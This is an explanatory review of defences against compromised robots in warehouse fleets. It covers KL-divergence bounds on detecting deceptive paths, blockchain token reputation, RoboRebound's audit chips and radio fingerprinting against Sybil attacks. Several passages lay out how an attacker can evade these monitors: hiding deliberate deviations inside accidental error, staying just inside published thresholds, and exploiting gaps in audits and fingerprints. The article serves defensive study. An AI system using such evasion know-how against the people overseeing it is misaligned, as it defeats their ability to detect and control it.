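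They measure the difference between the robot's behaviour and the expected behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(x) be the probability that the deceptive robot takes path x, and Q(x) the probability that an honest one does. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible paths. The result is zero if the two behave alike, and it grows as the deceptive robot does more things that an honest one would rarely do.

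Their small example translates easily to a warehouse. Suppose that an honest robot slides into a forbidden area on 10% of its trips because the floor is slippery. An attacker wants the robot to go there on at least 20% of trips. If it drives there on purpose every time, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. But it needs to do so on only 11% of trips, because accidents will supply the rest. The divergence is then

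0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04.

The chance that an honest robot would produce a record this bad over n trips is roughly e^(−n·KL). For a robot that always goes to the forbidden area, this is 10% after one trip and 0.1% after three. For the robot that does so on purpose only 11% of the time, it is still about 1% after 100 trips. (The formula is only a rough guide. The exact chance of 20 or more accidents in 100 trips is about 0.2%.)

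The supervisor can make deception harder by giving strict orders. Karabag and colleagues simulated a robot on a 20 × 20 grid that moved in the intended direction 70% of the time. Its orders were to visit a yellow cell and then a green one, but its hidden goal was a 30% chance of reaching a red one. The best deceptive policy followed orders as far as the yellow cell, then headed for the red one, where the deviation could pass for random motion error. The policy's divergence was 2.975 when the orders kept an honest robot to nearly one path, and 0.899 when they were looser. With the looser orders, the supervisor would need about three times as many runs to gather the same evidence.

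If an honest robot could never end up in the forbidden area, the divergence would be infinite and one reliable sighting there would prove the deception. The attacker has an excuse only because honest robots can end up there by error. The attacker also has the easier calculation. Karabag and colleagues showed that finding the best deceptive policy is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently, while finding the best orders to guard against it is not a convex problem.

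By the same measure, a patient attacker could hide among missed sightings for weeks. If honest robots are missing from 1 sighting in 1,000 and a compromised one from 2 in 1,000, the controller needs on the order of 10,000 sightings of that robot to tell them apart with much confidence. In a fleet of 100 robots with 1,000 sightings an hour between them, this would take about six weeks, during which the robot could make around ten secret trips. If the controller tests all 100 robots at the 1% level, it will also accuse about one honest robot on average.

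### Reputation on a blockchain

Some researchers have used a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can alter, to track which robots are reliable. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo had robots estimate what share of a floor was white. Each robot paid digital tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens if it was close to the swarm's average. Robots that kept sending false values ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. With 9 of 24 robots sending false values, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points.

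The scheme used modest computing resources. In a 10-hour simulation with 120 robots, the blockchain grew to 73.6 MB, and each robot used an average of 2.11 KB per second of bandwidth. But the robots took longer to agree when there were more attackers, and the record is secure only while most of the robots maintaining it are honest. The scheme also penalised two honest robots for a long time because their first few readings happened to be inaccurate.

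The published rule for what counts as "close" is another weakness. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers that always reported 9 percentage points below the average, just inside the limit of 10. These attackers defeated the earlier scheme. Zhang and Sundaram warned in 2011 that an attacker could use a fixed limit this way to pull a group slowly towards any value.

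Zakir and colleagues instead let robots vote each other out by criteria that the robots don't publish. When new robots could vote almost at once, compromised newcomers voted out honest robots, and the blockchain could stall because too few honest robots remained to maintain it. Requiring newcomers to supply ten valid estimates before voting worked much better, but the swarm still removed some honest robots, partly because voters treated nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion. Honest robots' estimates also become nearly identical as they approach the right answer.

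## Can hardware or radio signals expose an impostor that no robot sees?

Between sightings, the controller has to rely on a compromised robot's own reports of its location. Some researchers have tried to make these reports checkable by adding chips that the attacker can't reprogram. Others look for evidence in the radio signals that carry the robot's messages.

### How RoboRebound works

Gandhi and colleagues designed RoboRebound, their 2025 hardware defence, for an attacker who can reprogram a robot's main computer but can't rewire the robot. They don't trust the main computer, because it has to accept new software for new missions, so they add two small chips with fixed programs to each robot. A sensor chip sits between the sensors and the main computer, and an actuator chip sits between the main computer and the motors and radio, so every sensor reading, motor command and outgoing radio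 message passes through one of them.

The checking works like this, if at most F robots are compromised:

1. The main computer keeps a log of its sensor readings, motor commands and radio messages.
2. As the same data passes through the chips, each chip updates a short code, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ). Here dᵢ is the new data, ‖ joins it to the previous code, and H is a hash function, which condenses any data into a few bytes. Changing one entry in the log would change every later code.
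3. Every few seconds, the robot asks others nearby for an audit. It sends them the latest part of its log, a snapshot of its software's state at the start of that part, and the chips' codes with a cryptographic seal that only the chips can produce.
4. Each auditor recomputes the codes from the log. If they differ from the chips' codes, someone has altered the log.
5. The auditor then runs its own copy of the correct software on the logged sensor readings and incoming messages. The copy should produce exactly the commands and messages in the log.
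6. If everything matches, the auditor returns a token, which is valid for a limited time and only for that robot.
7. The robot's actuator chip counts the fresh tokens. If it has them from fewer than F + 1 other robots, it puts the robot into a safe mode, for example by disconnecting the motors.

Suppose robot 12 is ordered down aisle 4 but turns off at the first junction. If its log includes the turn, the replay fails, because the correct software would have driven straight. If the log leaves the turn out, it doesn't match the actuator chip's code. A false position report also fails the replay, because the correct software would have sent the true position. If robot 12 stops requesting audits, its tokens run out.

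Robot 12 fails its next audit even if it returns in time for the next sighting, because the chips' codes still record the detour. The replay should also expose a robot that stops at a busy junction for no reason, which co-observation can't do.

Accomplices help a compromised robot less here than they do against a single witness. With F = 3, the robot needs four tokens but can get at most three from accomplices.

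### Bounded-time interaction

Gandhi and colleagues call the guarantee "bounded-time interaction". After a compromised robot first misbehaves, its actuator chip shuts it down within T_val, the time for which a token stays valid.

This is weaker than the traditional goal in fault-tolerant computing, which is to hide the effects of a few faulty computers completely. The usual method is to have several computers make the same calculation and accept the majority result. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this suits robots badly. Outvoting a robot doesn't stop its motors, and an attacker who takes over a robot could also take over all the computers on board. Computers on other robots would respond too slowly and might drift out of radio range.

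How much harm a robot can do within the time limit depends on its speed. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots at Ocado, an online grocer, that can drive at 8 metres per second. In their tests, robots requested audits every 4 seconds. T_val has to be longer than that because an audit takes time, but the paper doesn't give its value. In the worst case, a robot moving at 8 metres per second would therefore travel more than 32 metres before the shutdown.

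If tokens lasted 6 seconds, the worst case would be 48 metres. The attacker would get the full 48 metres only by turning off just after requesting new tokens. If the attacker turned off just before the next request, the tokens would already be 4 seconds old, leaving 2 seconds, or 16 metres. The robot also needs some distance to stop. A forklift moving at 1.6 metres per second would cover at most 9.6 metres in 6 seconds.

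So RoboRebound wouldn't keep a fast robot out of a forbidden zone 20 metres away. Gandhi and colleagues suggest extra precautions where the delay matters, such as keeping robots further apart. But an expired token stops the robot in a way the attacker's software can't override, whereas a missed sighting only raises an alarm.

### What the tests showed and what the chips cost

Gandhi and colleagues measured the chips' speed on a real wheeled robot, but tested the defence against an attack only in simulation. They used the flock of 25 robots that a single attacker had kept from its destination. With RoboRebound switched on, the attacker's audits began to fail immediately and its actuator chip soon disabled it. The other robots ended up roughly where they would have without an attack. No robots crashed in any of the simulations, and no honest robot went into safe mode.

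They present this as an illustration, since nobody can test every possible attack. The guarantee depends on the argument that an attacker can't forge the codes or tokens.

The chips are ordinary microcontrollers that cost about €3.16 each, or €6.32 per robot. Their programs have 106 and 145 lines of code, short enough for people to check carefully. With F = 3 and ten other robots in contact, the worst-case load was 17.28% of the actuator chip's capacity and 5.99% of the sensor chip's.

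Most of that load comes from audits, and the actuator chip has room to run them more often. If the audit work grew in proportion to audit frequency, one audit per second would use roughly two thirds of the chip's capacity. The window could then be much shorter than in the tests, as long as the tokens came back quickly enough over the radio.

Audits also need bandwidth. A robot's log grew by up to 0.8 kilobytes per second, and the robot has to send it to F + 1 auditors. With F = 3, this takes about 26 kilobits per second, compared with 0.15 kilobits per second for the flock's own position messages, but it is still little for a modern wireless network. In simulations with up to 324 robots at a constant spacing, the bandwidth per robot levelled off as the flock grew, because robots interact only with their neighbours.

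These figures are for robots that log a few small readings per second. Gandhi and colleagues say that such tiny chips would have difficulty handling data from lidar, which measures distances with a laser and produces far more data. A warehouse robot that navigates by lidar or camera would need more powerful chips with longer programs, which are harder to trust. The €6 figure also doesn't include the redesigned circuit board, so the defence suits new robots better than existing ones.

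### What RoboRebound takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't alter the hardware. Someone with a soldering iron could bypass or replace the chips, and a well-equipped laboratory might read out the secret key, which all the chips in a fleet share. An attacker who extracted it from one robot could presumably forge tokens for the others. A dishonest repair technician is therefore a more serious threat here than a remote hacker.

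There must also be enough honest robots in radio range. With F = 3, a healthy robot needs four auditors, and its own chip will shut it down if it works alone in a far corner. Compromised robots could try to surround a healthy one and refuse to audit it. Gandhi and colleagues think radio would usually reach past them, and cite outdoor tests in which flying robots communicated almost perfectly within 20 metres. In a warehouse, the central controller could perhaps do the audits itself, since the other defences already rely on it being trustworthy.

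Replay works only if the software is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same outputs). Many control programs are, but one that makes random choices would fail audits even when running correctly, unless it also logged those choices in a form that auditors could check.

A less obvious gap is that the sensor chip certifies what a sensor measured, and that measurement may be wrong. If an attacker misleads a robot with false location signals, the robot still passes its audits, because its log accurately records the sensor readings and the replay matches. Detecting this attack requires evidence from outside the robot.

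### Why a radio signal reveals its source

A radio signal reaches a receiver directly and also by bouncing off walls and objects, so it arrives from several directions at different strengths. This pattern is the transmitter's fingerprint. It depends on the room and on where the transmitter is, so an attacker can't change it by altering what a message says.

*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses fingerprints to detect Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many robots. The fake robots may claim to be in different places, but their messages have nearly the same fingerprint because they come from the same transmitter. The method needs no secret keys.

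Measuring the direction of a signal normally takes a large array of antennas, which a small robot can't carry. Gil and colleagues used a drone with two ordinary Wi-Fi antennas 20 cm apart. The drone turned once on the spot, and software combined the measurements from different angles as if they came from an array.

An attacker might try to disguise the invented robots by transmitting more strongly for some than for others. To counter this, the software uses the ratio between the signals at the two antennas. If the attacker makes the signal twice as strong, it doubles at both antennas and the ratio stays the same.

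Each robot i then gets a confidence score between 0 and 1:

αᵢ = βᵢ × ∏ (1 − γᵢⱼ), where the product runs over all other robots j.

The similarity γᵢⱼ is close to 1 if robots i and j have matching fingerprints. The honesty score βᵢ is close to 1 if the signal arrives from the direction where robot i claims to be. For example, a robot with an honesty score of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.02 to its only neighbour gets an overall score of 0.95 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.93. If the similarity were 0.97, the overall score would be 0.03. The system treats any robot with an overall score below 0.5 as fake.

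### How well fingerprints worked

The journal version, *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), gives the fullest results. The tests were in a 10 × 8 m room with walls and obstacles. One drone listened either to ten honest robots or to nine honest robots and an attacker that invented two to nine more. The table compares fingerprints with a simpler method that uses only signal strength.

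| Attacker | Fakes detected by fingerprint | False alarms | Fakes detected by signal strength | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

Clutter makes fingerprints more distinctive. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, the drone could distinguish two transmitters only if their directions differed by at least 3 degrees. In an ordinary room, it could distinguish them even when they were in the same direction, because their signals bounced off the surroundings differently. A warehouse full of metal shelving should produce plenty of reflections, although nobody seems to have tested the method in one.

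In a delivery test, a drone had to visit two honest customers while an attacker reported six false locations. Averaged over ten layouts, the ideal route was 10.91 m long. The drone flew 12.05 m when it used fingerprints and 20.92 m when it used signal strength. Visiting every reported location would have taken 41.78 m.

A false-alarm rate of 3% to 6% is still high for daily use. In a fleet of 100 honest robots, one round of checks would flag three to six.

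### Later work on radio trust

More measurements can reduce these errors, but they take time. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025), each robot keeps a running total for every neighbour. Each message comes with a trust reading between 0 and 1, and the robot subtracts ½ from the reading and adds the result to the total. It trusts the neighbour while the total is zero or more. If an honest neighbour's first three readings are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, the totals are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the robot wrongly ignores it after the first message but trusts it after the second and third.

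To avoid acting on early mistakes, the robot at first relies mostly on its own initial value and gradually gives its trusted neighbours more weight. If it does this slowly, the group takes longer to agree but ends up closer to what the honest robots would have agreed on among themselves. Unlike W-MSR, the method doesn't need a densely connected network, but it does need the readings to be right on average. A metal shelf that distorts a robot's signal in the same way every time could break that assumption. Ballotta and colleagues tested the method in simulated vehicle platoons.

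Fingerprints can also repair a weakness in W-MSR, which discards a fixed number of extreme values. *Spoof Resilient Coordination in Distributed and Robust Robotic Networks* (Renganathan, Fathian and colleagues, 2021) proves that one compromised robot in the right place can defeat W-MSR by inventing F extra identities. The paper's version first removes neighbours whose fingerprints are too similar, then applies W-MSR to the rest. It can cope with any number of invented robots if the fingerprints are free of noise. With noise, some errors remain, and the paper gives an upper limit on their probability.

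Other researchers have tried to simplify the equipment. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) introduced ScatterID, which attaches small battery-free tags to a robot with a single antenna. The robot makes the tags reflect incoming signals in turn, which creates extra signal paths for it to compare. A later version, *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020), also handles attackers who work together. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) keeps the spinning technique but has robots pool their judgements about which neighbours to reject.

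The approach is still under development. *Do You Trust Me?*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, describes current experiments in Gil's laboratory. A team of blue robots tries to agree on a direction while red robots invent identities or report false positions. The blue robots work out which messages come from the same source and learn over time which senders to ignore.

### One identity in the wrong place

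A physical masquerade needs only one identity. When robot 12 falsely reports that it is in aisle 4, it uses its own transmitter, so the signal carries its own fingerprint. Comparing that fingerprint with those of the other robots therefore won't reveal the false report. The signal can expose robot 12 only if it also shows where the robot is.

The honesty score helps only partly, because it compares the signal's direction with the reported position, and direction doesn't determine distance. If the receiver is at the end of aisle 4, a robot 5 metres down the aisle and one 30 metres down it are in the same direction.

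Accuracy also falls with distance. In the 2017 experiments, the expected error was about 2.7 degrees, including errors in the reported positions. That is a sideways error of roughly half a metre at 10 metres. At 50 metres it is 2.4 metres, which is enough to mistake one aisle for the next. The reported positions came from a motion-capture system, which a warehouse is unlikely to have.

Reflections make fingerprints easier to tell apart, but they may weaken this check. The software compares the reported direction with the nearest peak in the fingerprint, and that peak could be a reflection. If robot 12's signal bounces off a shelf in aisle 4, the robot may pass the check for that aisle while it is somewhere else.

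Adding a second receiver elsewhere in the room helps, because the two directions cross at a point. Receivers can also measure distance by timing how long a robot takes to answer a signal. A compromised robot can delay its answer to seem further away, but it shouldn't be able to answer a signal that hasn't reached it yet. With three receivers in a triangle, this is enough to expose any false position inside the triangle, because the robot would have to seem closer than it really is to at least one of them. (An accomplice could still answer from the false position if it had robot 12's secret key.)

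*Range-Based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring For Cyberattacks and Faults* (Vijay, Pant and colleagues, 2025) uses distances measured between the robots, so the fleet doesn't need fixed receivers. However, compromised robots then take part in the measurements.

### Fixed cameras and independent positioning

A positioning system provides an independent check only if something other than the robot calculates the robot's position. If a robot calculates its own position from satellite or Wi-Fi signals and sends the result to the controller, the controller is still relying on the robot's own report. Gil and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that positioning by Wi-Fi or mobile-phone signals works indoors. They expect future 6G phone networks to offer positioning as a standard service, which might let a warehouse check its robots' positions independently without installing its own receivers.

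A fixed camera observes the robot's body and doesn't depend on radio, so false messages and borrowed keys make no difference. But covering a large hall takes many cameras. A ceiling camera 8 metres up with a 90-degree view covers a square of floor 16 metres wide, so a hall of 100 × 100 metres would need 49 of them, and more if tall shelves blocked the view into the aisles.

But the operator may not have to watch the whole hall. If the forbidden zone is a room with sensitive equipment, one or two cameras at the entrance can cover it. There is no need to identify the robot or check the observation schedule, because no robot should be there. This works less well for temporary zones, which can appear anywhere.

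There is little published evidence on what these options would cost a real fleet, but the factors that determine each option's cost are fairly clear.

| Method | Where it works | What the cost depends on | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboRebound's chips | Wherever enough honest robots are in radio range | The number of robots, at about €6 each plus new circuit boards | Altered hardware and false signals fed to the sensors |
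| One radio receiver | Within its range, with less accuracy further away | The number of receivers | A robot in the right direction but at the wrong distance |
| Several radio receivers | Mainly the area between them | Floor area and the number of obstacles | An accomplice that transmits from the false position |
| Fixed cameras | Wherever they have a clear view | Floor area, or only the size of the forbidden zones | Anything behind a shelf |

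The chips for a small fleet of a hundred robots would cost €632, probably less than the cameras for even a small part of a large hall. For an existing fleet, cameras may well be cheaper, because the operator would have to modify every robot to add the chips.
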